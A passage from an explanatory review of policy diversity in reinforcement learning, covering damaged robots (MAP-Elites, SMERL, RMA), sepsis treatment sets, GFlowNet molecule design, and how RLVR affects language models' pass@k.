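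An equilibrium policy also gives up some profit against weak opponents. Suppose somebody plays rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time. The equilibrium policy averages 0 against this player, while always playing paper averages 0.25. But if the opponent notices and switches to scissors, paper loses every game. A compromise that plays the equilibrium policy in 80% of games and paper in the other 20% averages 0.05 and has an exploitability of 0.2. (In richer games, an equilibrium policy does profit from many outright mistakes. It just doesn't adapt to make the most of them.)

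*StratFormer* (2026) describes an agent trained to find such a compromise in games with hidden information. The agent first learns to recognise how its opponent plays, then learns to exploit it. In the second stage, a penalty keeps the agent near equilibrium play, and the penalty's weight depends on how exploitable the opponent is. The agent trains against 50 opponents that range from fairly sound to very weak, and also spends a tenth of its training against an equilibrium player. As with Fictitious Co-Play, training this single agent needed a varied set of other players.

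The guarantee doesn't hold with more than two players. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and anyone who chooses differently from the other two gives each of them 1 point. If all three choose at random, each averages 0 points and nobody can gain by changing policy alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if two of them switch to always choosing heads, the player who still chooses at random differs from them half the time and loses an average of 1 point per game.

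The same game has two other equilibria, one in which everybody chooses heads and one in which everybody chooses tails. A player from the first who joins two players from the second loses 2 points every time, although all three follow policies that worked well in their original groups. This resembles a clash of conventions in a cooperative game, even though the players are competing. To do well, the newcomer has to find out what the others are doing.

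## Robots that are damaged or meet new conditions

How much a broken leg harms a policy depends on how much the policy uses that leg, whereas an opponent chooses moves that harm a particular policy. A fault in the left leg ruins a policy that hops on that leg but hardly affects one that hops the same way on the right. Similarly, a slippery floor is worse for a gait that pushes hard sideways than for one that places its feet straight down.

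Suppose any one gait has a 20% chance of still working after an unknown fault. If a robot has five gaits and their chances are independent, at least one of them works with probability

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

and with 20 gaits the figure is 0.99. But if all the gaits rely on the same legs, they work or fail together, and the chance stays at 20% however many there are. (The ten CoinRun agents that all ran past the coin failed together in this way.) Extra policies therefore help only if they fail in different situations, and the robot still has to find one that works.

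### A map of 13,000 gaits

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, tackled both problems with a real six-legged robot. (Fu and colleagues cite the 2015 journal version of this work.)

The robot's controller repeats a fixed rhythm. Six numbers for each of its six legs set how far the joints swing, when they move and how long they stay raised. Each number can take 21 values, which gives more than 10⁴⁷ possible controllers. The score is the distance the robot walks in five seconds. The search changes the numbers at random instead of using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but the score serves the same purpose as a return.

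Cully and colleagues describe each gait by the share of time that each leg touches the ground, rounded to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. With six legs, this gives 5⁶ = 15,625 kinds of gait. An algorithm called MAP-Elites then looks for the fastest gait of each kind:

1. It simulates 400 random controllers and files each one under its kind.
2. It copies a randomly chosen stored controller and gives each of the 36 numbers a 5% chance of changing.
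3. It simulates the copy and stores it if its place in the map is empty or holds a slower gait.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has simulated 40 million controllers.

The map holds about 13,000 gaits. Making it took two weeks on a 16-core computer, but each robot design needs only one map, and engineers can make it before the robot leaves the laboratory.

This procedure does not require a gait to be near-optimal. It keeps a slow gait that never uses the middle left leg as long as no gait of the same kind is faster. That gait has little use on an intact robot, but it may be the best one available if that leg breaks off. A rule like the one Zahavy and colleagues use, which requires every policy to earn at least 90% of the best reward, might have discarded it.

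### Choosing what to try next

When the robot's speed drops, it tries the gait with the highest predicted speed and measures how fast it actually walks. It then corrects its predictions for similar gaits as well, using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every untested gait a predicted speed and an uncertainty. The prediction for a gait x after t trials is

$$\mu_t(x) = P(x) + \mathbf{k}^{\top} K^{-1} (\mathbf{m} - \mathbf{p})$$

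Here P(x) is the gait's speed in simulation, **m** lists the measured speeds of the gaits tried so far, and **p** lists their simulated speeds. The vector **k** holds the similarity between x and each tried gait, and the matrix K holds the similarities among those gaits, with a small allowance for measurement noise. The robot next tries the gait with the highest $\mu_t(x) + 0.05\,\sigma_t(x)$, where σ is the uncertainty.

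Suppose gaits A, B and C have simulated speeds of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.27 metres per second. B differs from A only in keeping one leg on the ground for an extra quarter of the time, while C never uses a leg that A keeps on the ground constantly. The robot tries A and reaches only 0.05, which is 0.25 below the prediction. It then lowers its predictions for the other gaits according to their similarity to A, which is 0.75 for B and 0.06 for C under the similarity function that Cully and colleagues used. The prediction for B falls to 0.10 and the one for C only to 0.25, so the robot tries C next.

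The search stops when a tested gait reaches at least 90% of the highest speed the model still predicts for any gait. Cully and colleagues also set a limit of 20 trials, which ended the search in only 2 of 240 experiments. The table gives median speeds in metres per second, from 40 experiments per condition.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
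| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Across the four kinds of damage, the search took a median of 8 trials and 66 seconds. The robot regained about two thirds of its undamaged speed with one leg missing and about half with two missing.

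The hand-designed gait can't adapt, so it is an easy baseline to beat. Cully and colleagues made a better comparison in simulations where they removed parts of their method. Without the map, a similar search through the 36 numbers failed to find working gaits.

After the robot lost its middle left leg, most of the gaits with high predicted speeds in the map were slow, and those that stayed fast were among the gaits that used this leg least. This is grade 3 evidence (nearly equal training scores but unequal results elsewhere). Errors in the simulator may explain some of the failures, but probably not most of them, since the undamaged robot needed a median of only three trials.

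The results barely changed when Cully and colleagues described gaits by the tilt of the body instead of leg contact. They also held up in simulation when the team used six features drawn at random from a list of 63. So the choice of diversity measure seems to matter less here than in the football experiments, perhaps because almost any description separates thousands of gaits well enough.

It mattered more for a robot arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin. Such an arm can usually reach a point in many ways, but its map kept only one posture for each position of the gripper. In 12 of 14 damage conditions the arm always got within 5 cm of the target. In the other two it succeeded only 60% and 80% of the time, because the postures that would have worked were not in the map. Cully and colleagues attribute these failures to their simple description of behaviour.

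The robot's body also limits the method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) points out that good policies for an intact robot are likely to keep working after the robot is damaged mainly in complex machines, such as humanoids and robots with many legs.

### Five behaviours and five test episodes

Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to store several behaviours in one network. Their method, SMERL, aims to solve

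$$\max \; I(\tau; z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(\pi_z) \ge R(\pi^*) - \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } z$$

where z is the behaviour code and I(τ; z), the mutual information, measures how much a trajectory τ reveals about the code that produced it. In practice, the agent receives this reward at each step:

$$r + \alpha\, \mathbb{1}\big[R(\pi_z) \ge R(\pi^*) - \varepsilon\big]\,\big(\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\big)$$

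A second network predicts the code from the state s and assigns probability q to the correct one. With five equally common codes, each code's probability p is 0.2. If q is 0.9, the bonus before scaling by α is ln 4.5, or about 1.5. If q is also 0.2, the bonus is zero. The term in square brackets is 1 when the return is near-optimal and 0 otherwise, so an agent gets no bonus for behaving differently until it has mastered the task.

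Kumar and colleagues trained three simulated bodies (a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and HalfCheetah) without disturbances. They then put an obstacle in the way, pushed on a joint from step 10 to step 15, or temporarily switched off some motors. The agent ran each of its five behaviours for one episode and kept the best.

The table shows how much this choice can help when HalfCheetah is pushed. For each force, it compares the return of the behaviour that scored highest in training with the return of the behaviour that scored highest at that force.

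| Force on the joint | Best behaviour in training | Best behaviour at this force |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −72 | −72 |
| 100 | −84 | −84 |
| 300 | −424 | −223 |
| 500 | −670 | −284 |
| 700 | −914 | −770 |
| 900 | −1,283 | −1,238 |

Having five behaviours makes no difference under weak pushes, helps a lot under moderate ones, and hardly helps under the strongest, where all five do badly. The last column also slightly overstates the benefit, since a single test episode may not identify the best behaviour.

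On all three bodies and under all three disturbances, SMERL was at least as robust as the standard algorithm, whether that algorithm trained one policy or used five codes without a diversity bonus. These comparisons used three seeds. A simpler method that always gave the bonus did better than SMERL when the walker's motors failed. Motor failure is the disturbance closest to real damage, so SMERL's rule of withholding the bonus from sub-optimal behaviours may not be the best one for a robot that might break.

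Kumar and colleagues also prove that every near-optimal deterministic policy is the best one in some changed environment that meets their two conditions: the environment's best policy is near-optimal in training, and that policy follows the same trajectories before and after the change. An agent that learned all of these policies would therefore be ready for every such change.

The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and enough codes to cover all the policies. Five codes are unlikely to be enough. Its condition on trajectories fits a blocked route, as in the maze, and Kumar and colleagues treat small disturbances in general as meeting it. But a robot with a failed motor usually moves differently even if its policy stays the same, so the experiments are a better guide to damage than the proof.

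Testing each behaviour from the beginning also assumes that the robot can start again. In *Diversity for Contingency* (Rietz and Stork, 2023), an agent that gets stuck on a blocked route backs up a few steps, follows a spare policy for a while and then returns to its main one. This worked in a simple navigation task, but Rietz and Stork chose the number of steps by hand and reported no success rates.

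### Ten ordinary seeds

Ordinary training can already produce different gaits from different seeds, so it is again the natural baseline. In *Open-Ended Diverse Solution Discovery with Regulated Behavior Patterns for Cross-Domain Adaptation*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) compared it with their own method, DiR, using sets of ten policies. They damaged simulated robots, including the four-legged Ant, and ran every policy for 20 episodes. They reported the best policy's return, averaged over eight repetitions.

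| Damage | Ordinary training, ten seeds | DvD | SMERL | DiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, broken leg | 2,868 | 2,678 | 2,308 | 3,060 |
| Walker, broken foot | 1,006 | 1,016 | 1,010 | 1,342 |
| Ant, broken ankle | 1,119 | 1,095 | 1,177 | 1,365 |
| Ant, broken hip | 2,222 | 1,998 | 2,148 | 2,534 |

Sets of policies trained the ordinary way from different random seeds did better than SMERL in two of these four tests and better than DvD in three. DiR had the highest average return in all four, although returns varied a lot between repetitions. A single ordinary policy did much worse than the sets, so a large part of the benefit may come from having ten policies to choose from. On the one-legged hopper, DiR did no better than the other methods, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to the few ways such a body can move.

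Testing ten policies for 20 episodes each takes 200 episodes, more than most damaged robots could run. Cully's robot typically needed only eight short trials to choose among 13,000 gaits.

### One policy that works out its conditions

Instead of storing alternative policies, a designer can use domain randomisation, which means training one policy in many versions of the simulator with different friction, masses and motor strengths. However, a policy that can't detect which version it is running in has to move cautiously in all of them.

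Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, a different team from the one behind SMERL, trained a four-legged robot to infer its conditions. In simulation, one network compresses 17 numbers that describe the conditions, $e_t$, into a code of eight numbers, and the policy uses this code to choose its action:

$$z_t = \mu(e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t, a_{t-1}, z_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the robot's state. A real robot can't read $e_t$ directly. But if its joints move less than the motors should have moved them, the robot may be carrying a load. Another network therefore learns to estimate $z_t$ from the last half second of states and actions. The code in SMERL selects a behaviour and stays fixed for an episode, while this one describes the robot's conditions and changes up to ten times a second.

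The researchers tested several controllers in simulation, with conditions slightly outside the training range.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Search for a good code by trial | 41.7% |
| Policy without the adaptation network | 52.1% |
| Domain randomisation | 62.4% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Policy that receives the true conditions | 76.2% |

Conditions in this test changed about once a second on average. A robot that needs several eight-second trials to choose a gait could never keep up, so the test strongly favours continuous adaptation.

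RMA also worked on a real robot without further training. The robot crossed an oily plastic sheet with plastic on its feet in 90% of runs. It carried loads of up to 12 kg, equal to its own weight, although the loads in training were at most 6 kg.

RMA's training varied motor strength only between 90% and 110% of normal, so a dead motor is far outside that range. A robot carrying a heavy load mostly needs more force, but one missing a leg may need a different gait, and nothing in RMA's training rewards learning one.

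A single adaptive policy should match or beat a set of policies when training included something close to the new conditions and the robot's recent movements show what has changed. A set has the advantage when nobody simulated the fault, provided that one of its behaviours avoids the broken part and the robot has time to find it. None of these studies compares an adaptive policy with a large map of gaits on the same unforeseen damage, so these conclusions are inferred from how the methods work.

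Designers can also include faults in training. According to *FT-WBC* (2026), which studies four-legged robots that carry an arm, many earlier policies cover a predefined range of joint faults, and some newer ones aim to handle faults outside that range. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) uses expert policies for a healthy robot and three kinds of leg failure, with behaviours that range from a normal trot to dragging the body along. This controller is in effect a set of policies, but its designers listed the faults in advance.

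Other recent work extends what a single policy can do. *LocoFormer* (2025) presents one policy that controls a variety of legged and wheeled robots and adapts using a long record of its own experience. If the training bodies are varied enough, such a policy might also be able to control a robot with a missing leg. Bellegarda and Ijspeert gave their quadruped a limp that it had never used in training, with three legs in step and the fourth half a cycle behind, and it still climbed stairs at high speed. But that robot was undamaged and the researchers specified the limp, whereas a damaged robot would have to find a suitable one itself.

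### When a trial can break the robot

A robot that tests unfamiliar behaviours may damage itself further. Xu and colleagues warn that diverse policies could cause catastrophic damage to real machines if their behaviour is unrestricted. For example, they want a four-legged robot to learn different ways of walking but not to roll on the ground. They ran all their experiments in simulation, so the risk to real machines is a reason for their method rather than a finding.

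DiR limits which differences earn a bonus. A network trained on an earlier policy's experience guesses which action a took the robot from state s to state s′, and the new policy earns

$$-\log T\big(a \mid f(s), f(s')\big)$$

where T is the probability that this network gives to the action, and f removes some of the information in each state. If f removes nothing, the two states almost give the action away, so there is little bonus to earn. If f removes the positions of the legs, the network can no longer tell how they moved, and the new policy can earn a bonus by using them differently. This steers the search towards new ways of stepping, but it doesn't forbid anything. A designer who needs a firm limit on force or tilt has to enforce it separately.

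When Cully and colleagues tested a robotic arm without a map of postures for comparison, the search often produced postures in which the arm hit itself. Hundreds of collisions can wear out the gearboxes, so the researchers checked these postures in simulation first. They skipped this check for postures from the map, which all avoid self-collision on an intact arm. Kumar, Fu and colleagues stopped tests early when a controller failed drastically. They argue that collecting even three to five minutes of walking data for adaptation may be impractical, because a robot without a good policy keeps falling.

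### Policies that act alike until something changes

A set can also contain policies that behave identically in training but fail differently later. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks to drive a simulated taxi, changing only the seed. The networks learned by imitating an optimal policy for completing five jobs, rather than from reward. Using a program that calculates every possible outcome exactly, the researchers found that 82 of the networks visited the same states, took the same actions and always finished all five jobs.

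These policies still differed in how sensitive they were to each input. For instance, some were more sensitive to the fuel level than to the taxi's horizontal position, and others were the reverse. Gross and colleagues call this the Rashomon effect, a term the statistician Leo Breiman used for models that fit the same data equally well but rely on different variables. They then tested five such policies on a task with more jobs. The table gives the probability of completing them all.

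| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Policy 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| Policy 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Policy 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Policy 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Any diversity measure based on behaviour in the original task would treat these five as identical, so keeping more than one of them would not increase the diversity measured by a search that used it.

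The majority vote takes the action that most of the five policies choose. With six or seven jobs, it does better than a policy picked at random, and it needs no test episodes. With eight jobs it always fails, while policy 2 sometimes succeeds. Gross and colleagues also report 100% success on up to ten jobs when the taxi may take any action chosen by at least one policy. That figure is the best case, because it assumes the taxi always takes the right one of those actions. It shows that the five policies together still contain a solution, but not that a taxi could find it while driving.

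Voting suits these policies because they agree throughout the original task. A robot with a trot, a gallop and a limp to choose from has to pick one and stay with it, because voting among them at every step could mix parts of all three strides and make it fall over.

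## Medicine, molecule design and language models

Unlike a damaged robot, which can try several gaits and keep the fastest, a doctor can't give one patient five treatments and keep whichever worked. Several policies can still help in medicine, because the reward usually leaves out things that matter to the patient. Someone who knows about those things can choose among treatments that earn the same reward.

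The usual reward in this research is survival, which is clear and easy to measure. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, expect many treatments to be nearly tied under this reward. For example, two doses of a drug may keep patients alive equally often even though the larger one has severe side effects. Adding side effects to the reward would break this tie, but patients disagree about how much a side effect matters, so it is hard to design one reward for everybody.

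### Sets of treatments

Tang and colleagues train a set-valued policy, which recommends a set of actions in each state and lets the clinician pick one. Since the program can't know which action the clinician will pick, it values each state by the worst action in the set:

$$V^\pi(s) = \min_{a \in \pi(s)} Q^\pi(s, a)$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action a now and the worst recommended action at every later step. The policy must satisfy

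$$V^\pi(s) \ge (1 - \zeta)\,V^*(s)$$

in every state, where ζ is a margin that the designer picks.

This margin is a percentage, unlike the fixed margin ε that Kumar and colleagues use. Suppose the value is 80 for a fairly healthy patient's state and 20 for a very sick patient's. A fixed margin of 10 would allow a loss of an eighth of the first value and half of the second. A 5% margin would allow losses of 4 and 1.

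Small losses can compound into a large one if the set is built in the obvious way, by including every action within 5% of the best, assuming all later decisions are perfect. Suppose a patient needs ten decisions, and each has a second-best option that lowers the patient's value by 4%. Each option qualifies, but a clinician who picks the second-best every time leaves the patient with 0.96¹⁰, or 66%, of the best value.

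Tang and colleagues instead judge an action by the worst outcome that the later recommendations allow. In this example, their rule offers both options only at the last decision, because two losses of 4% would exceed the margin. They prove that the rule defines exactly one policy if a patient can never return to an earlier state and no reward is negative. Without those conditions, the sets of recommended actions may keep changing during training, especially if the margin is large or the algorithm looks far ahead.

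The study tested the algorithm on the records of 20,940 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a severe infection that damages organs. Every four hours, the policy chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. It earned 100 points if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. With a 5% margin, the algorithm recommended more than one action in half of the states.

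Many of the recommended alternatives were similar doses. Healthier patients had more alternatives, perhaps because treatment choice affects them less. Surprisingly, the algorithm often rated very high doses of both fluid and vasopressors as nearly equivalent to giving neither. Tang and colleagues, who include a critical-care physician, suggest that these patients may be so ill that the outcome is similar either way. Another possible explanation is that the algorithm groups together patients who need opposite treatments, because it sorts all patients into only 750 health states.

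### Whole courses of treatment

A set-valued policy offers a choice at every step, but some choices depend on each other. Masood and Doshi-Velez use the example of a drug that can be given in several small doses or a single large one. A clinician might prefer the large dose for a patient who is likely to forget the small ones. If the state doesn't record earlier doses, a policy that allows either choice each day also allows a large dose every day. Masood and Doshi-Velez therefore look for several complete policies, each consistent from step to step.

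They measure how different two policies are with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It starts from a similarity score k for two trajectories, which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are very different. Write $\bar{k}_{11}$ for the average similarity of two random trajectories from the first policy, $\bar{k}_{22}$ for that of two from the second, and $\bar{k}_{12}$ for that of one from each. Then

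$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}_{11} - 2\,\bar{k}_{12} + \bar{k}_{22}$$

The formula compares the similarity within each policy with the similarity between the two policies. In the maze, suppose two trips have a similarity of 1 if they use the same corridor and 0 if they don't. Comparing Left with Right gives 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. Comparing Left with a policy that picks a corridor at random gives 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, because half of the random policy's trips match Left's.

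Masood and Doshi-Velez train policies one at a time, adding to each new policy's return a multiple of its squared maximum mean discrepancy from the most similar earlier policy. They also applied a version of the method to the records of 9,860 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. Researchers can't run a new policy on past patients, so this version compared how probable the recorded trajectories were under each policy.

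The four resulting policies had estimated values of about 9.33, compared with 9.29 for the clinicians. In the paper's plot for one patient, the first policy almost always gave a low dose of vasopressors with a medium amount of fluid, while two others put more weight on medium and high doses of vasopressors. Masood and Doshi-Velez conclude that value alone can't distinguish the four, so clinicians should review them.

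This is grade 2 evidence (nearly equal scores but different behaviour) if the estimates are right. But the training rewarded policies for making the recorded treatments probable, rather than directly maximising the estimated value. This tends to keep policies close to what the clinicians did, which may be sensible for safety but also makes it less surprising that all the estimates were close to the clinicians' own value.

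### The trouble with old records

To estimate a new policy's value from old records, researchers often reweight the patients. If clinicians chose action a in state s with probability b(a | s), a patient's outcome gets the weight

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Patients whose treatment resembles the new policy's choices therefore count more. Suppose clinicians choose treatment B 10% of the time, and the new policy always chooses it. Over five decisions, one patient in 100,000 would have received B every time. Among 20,940 patients, the expected number is 0.2, so there would probably be nobody to learn from.

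Tang and colleagues reduced this problem by evaluating policies that put 99% of their probability on the recommended actions and 1% on the others. They also used two estimators that combine the weights with predictions of the return.

| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | Weighted doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Best single policy | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| Sets of actions with a 5% margin | 84.3 | 89.7 |

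The sets look 8% worse than the best single policy by one estimate and 3% worse by the other, so it isn't clear whether they stayed within the 5% margin. The clinicians' patients had an average return of 73.1. If we ignore discounting, this corresponds to a death rate of about 13%, and a return of 91.6 corresponds to about 4%. That would mean preventing two thirds of these deaths, so the estimates are probably too optimistic. Tang and colleagues warn that current methods for this kind of evaluation have serious limitations, and say their main aim was to find reasonable alternatives, not the best treatment.

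Missing information can also distort comparisons between treatments. If doctors gave B mainly to patients who looked sicker in ways nobody recorded, B would appear more harmful than it is. Two treatments can therefore look equal in the records when one is better, or look different when they are equally good.

### Why the best-looking molecule may disappoint

A chemist looking for a drug has a similar problem, but can usually test a batch of candidates. Researchers can't test every possible molecule, so they train a network to predict a property, such as how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, and use the prediction as a reward.

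The molecule with the highest predicted score also tends to be the one with the largest overestimate. Suppose 1,000 molecules all have a true score of 5, and the predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest prediction will be about 8.2 on average, although that molecule is no better than the rest. Testing ten similar molecules may not help, because the network is likely to overestimate them too, so a batch of dissimilar molecules is more likely to include a good one.

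*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* points out that several molecules may achieve the highest reward, and that the user may want to discover many of them. A chemist might want several even if the predictions were perfect.

Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, introduced generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, for this purpose. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the molecule x with the highest reward R(x), while a GFlowNet aims to produce each molecule with probability

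$$P(x) = \frac{R(x)}{\sum_{x'} R(x')}$$

If three molecules have rewards of 10, 9 and 1, a policy that maximises reward always makes the first. A perfectly trained GFlowNet makes them 50%, 45% and 5% of the time.

This can waste effort when poor candidates greatly outnumber good ones. Suppose 100 molecules each have a reward of 10 and a million each have a reward of 0.01. Together, the poor ones have ten times as much reward as the good ones, so they would make up 91% of the samples. Raising every reward to the fourth power before training solves this, because the good molecules then have almost all the reward. But a higher power also concentrates the samples on the molecules with the highest predicted rewards, so the designer must choose how much diversity to give up.

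A GFlowNet builds a molecule piece by piece. Its training is like working out how water should flow from an empty molecule, through partly built ones, to the finished molecules. Each finished molecule x drains an amount equal to its reward R(x), and at every partly built molecule the amount flowing in must equal the amount flowing out. The network learns flows that satisfy these conditions, and the policy chooses each next piece with probability proportional to the flow along the step that adds it.

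An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for choosing its sequence of actions more randomly, is simpler but can favour molecules that can be assembled in many orders. Suppose two molecules have the same reward, but one can be assembled in 70 ways and the other in only one. A policy that makes all 71 sequences equally likely produces the first molecule 99% of the time, whereas a GFlowNet produces each molecule half the time.

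Bengio and colleagues tested GFlowNets on a grid with several separate regions of high reward and on building molecules from a list of fragments. A network scored each molecule by predicting how well it would bind to a particular protein. The GFlowNet found more varied high-scoring molecules than PPO did. These were computer experiments, so they don't show that the molecules would work as drugs.

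*Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues, 2023) showed that ordinary reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus can produce the same result as a GFlowNet if the reward includes a correction for the different ways of building each object. *Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets* (Jain, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) combined GFlowNets with estimates of how uncertain each prediction is, to address a weakness of the original method, which samples a molecule too often when the prediction for it is far too optimistic.

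### Ten attempts at a maths problem

A language model is also a policy. It chooses a word or part of a word at each step, and its finished answer is a trajectory. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer to a maths or coding problem and rewards the correct ones.

Researchers often give the model several attempts at each problem. The measure pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If the model solves problem i with probability $p_i$ on each independent attempt, the expected share is

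$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1 - (1 - p_i)^k\right]$$

where N is the number of problems. Suppose model A always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the others, while model B solves every problem with probability 30%.

| Attempts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 2 | 60% | 51% |
| 3 | 60% | 66% |
| 10 | 60% | 97% |

Model A scores twice as high as model B with one attempt per problem, but B overtakes it with three. A third model that always solves the same 30% of the problems would have the same single-attempt score as B but would gain nothing from more attempts. So models with equal single-attempt scores can differ greatly in how much they gain from more attempts.

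The extra attempts are most useful when something can identify the correct one, such as a set of tests for a computer program. Pass@k measures how many problems a model can solve, not how many ways it can solve each one. A model that can solve every problem in only one way could have a perfect pass@k.

### Does reinforcement learning narrow a model?

Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), training often improved pass@1 but did not increase the number of problems the model could solve with many attempts, and sometimes reduced it. On this view, RLVR mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce occasionally.

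The training algorithm offers a plausible reason. GRPO, a popular method for RLVR, samples a group of G answers to each problem and gives answer i the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely in future. If every answer in the group is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the reward teaches the model nothing about that problem.

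Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1% of attempts. A group of eight answers contains a correct one only 8% of the time, so training rarely reinforces it. Training on other problems changes the same network and may make the correct solution even rarer. If its probability falls to 0.2%, the chance of finding it in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 40%, although pass@1 hardly changes.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports this pattern in a study of 3,000 problems. After ordinary GRPO training, the model stopped solving problems that the original model could solve only rarely. The paper's remedy is to train as usual on problems where the original model gives enough correct answers, and to keep the model close to its original behaviour on the riskier ones. This preserved the rare correct solutions.

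However, the loss is sometimes small. Cai and colleagues tested five models on three sets of maths problems and found that ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by only 0.5 percentage points. This is better evidence that ordinary RLVR adds few new solutions than that it destroys many old ones.

They then tried to help the models solve new problems. In each of three rounds, they gave the model 256 attempts per problem to find those just within or just beyond its reach. They chose 20 of these, trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions and then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the original models. The teacher supplied reasoning that the models might not have found alone, so the gain doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do without that help.

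Cai and colleagues also cite more favourable studies of RLVR, including some that found gains from longer, carefully controlled training and some that judged the reasoning as well as the answer. Judging the reasoning matters because a model can reach the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME, a competition used in their tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that made 256 random guesses at each problem would get at least one right on about 23% of them. A high pass@256 before training may therefore exaggerate what the original model could do.

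### Rewarding a set of attempts

One way to keep a policy from narrowing is to reward several attempts together. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2026), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, give a set of n trajectories the score

$$f(\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\tau_i)\right) d(\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n)$$

where R is each trajectory's return, scaled to between 0 and 1, and d is the fraction of the trajectories that are distinct, or zero if they are all the same. Hamid and colleagues used sets of four. Four successes by the same route score 0, four successes by two routes score 0.5, and four successes by four routes score 1.

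All the trajectories in a set get the same advantage, so a failed attempt can become more likely if it appears in a varied and mostly successful set. This is meant to keep the policy exploring promising approaches that don't work yet. The algorithm, a modified PPO, needs to restart episodes from chosen states to collect several continuations from the same point, which is impossible in some environments and can be resource-intensive in others.

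Most of the tests used grid worlds where an agent follows written instructions to find or move objects. Two routes counted as distinct if they visited different sets of rooms. The agents first learned from expert demonstrations, then trained by reinforcement learning on 50 fixed combinations of layout and instruction. After this training, the researchers also started the agents in different places, often in another room. The table gives success rates with one attempt. REINFORCE is a simple policy-gradient algorithm.

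| Task and starting position | PPO | REINFORCE | Set-based PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object, usual start | 46.2% | 73.0% | 80.2% |
| Go to an object, new start | 21.1% | 41.3% | 60.6% |
| Pick up an object, usual start | 33.4% | 39.8% | 63.2% |
| Pick up an object, new start | 12.5% | 22.0% | 33.4% |
| Four Rooms, usual start | 89.2% | 89.6% | 92.4% |
| Four Rooms, new start | 15.3% | 82.7% | 88.7% |

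The Four Rooms results are strong grade 3 evidence (nearly equal training scores but unequal results elsewhere). PPO and REINFORCE score less than half a point apart when they begin at the usual start, but the gap is 67 points when they begin at new ones. Set-based PPO did best in all six rows, but in Four Rooms it was only slightly better than REINFORCE, which had no diversity objective.

When given many attempts, REINFORCE and ordinary PPO solved fewer layouts in the harder grid worlds than the agent trained only on demonstrations. Set-based PPO generally matched or beat that agent. It kept solving more layouts up to about 80 attempts, while REINFORCE and ordinary PPO levelled off after about 20.

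In another test, a network had to name triangles in a graph it had learned from examples. Ordinary PPO produced more valid triangles than set-based PPO (84 against 77), but fewer distinct ones (48 against 76). These tasks are far simpler than answering open-ended questions, where even deciding whether two answers are distinct would be difficult.

### When variety beats being right

Multiplying reward by diversity can favour mistakes. Suppose a question has one correct answer and one wrong one, and the model gives four answers. A policy that is always right scores 0 under the formula above, because its answers are identical, while one that is right half the time averages 0.22. The policy with the highest average score is right only 63% of the time.

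*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* makes this general criticism and proposes a different reason for diversity, which is uncertainty about the reward. If a user asks for a restaurant and might want either Italian or Thai food, the model doesn't know which reward function applies. It therefore makes sense to offer both cuisines, but not to recommend a closed restaurant for the sake of variety.

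The proposed objective, ROSA+Max, uses a probability distribution ρ over reward functions and averages the best result among n answers:

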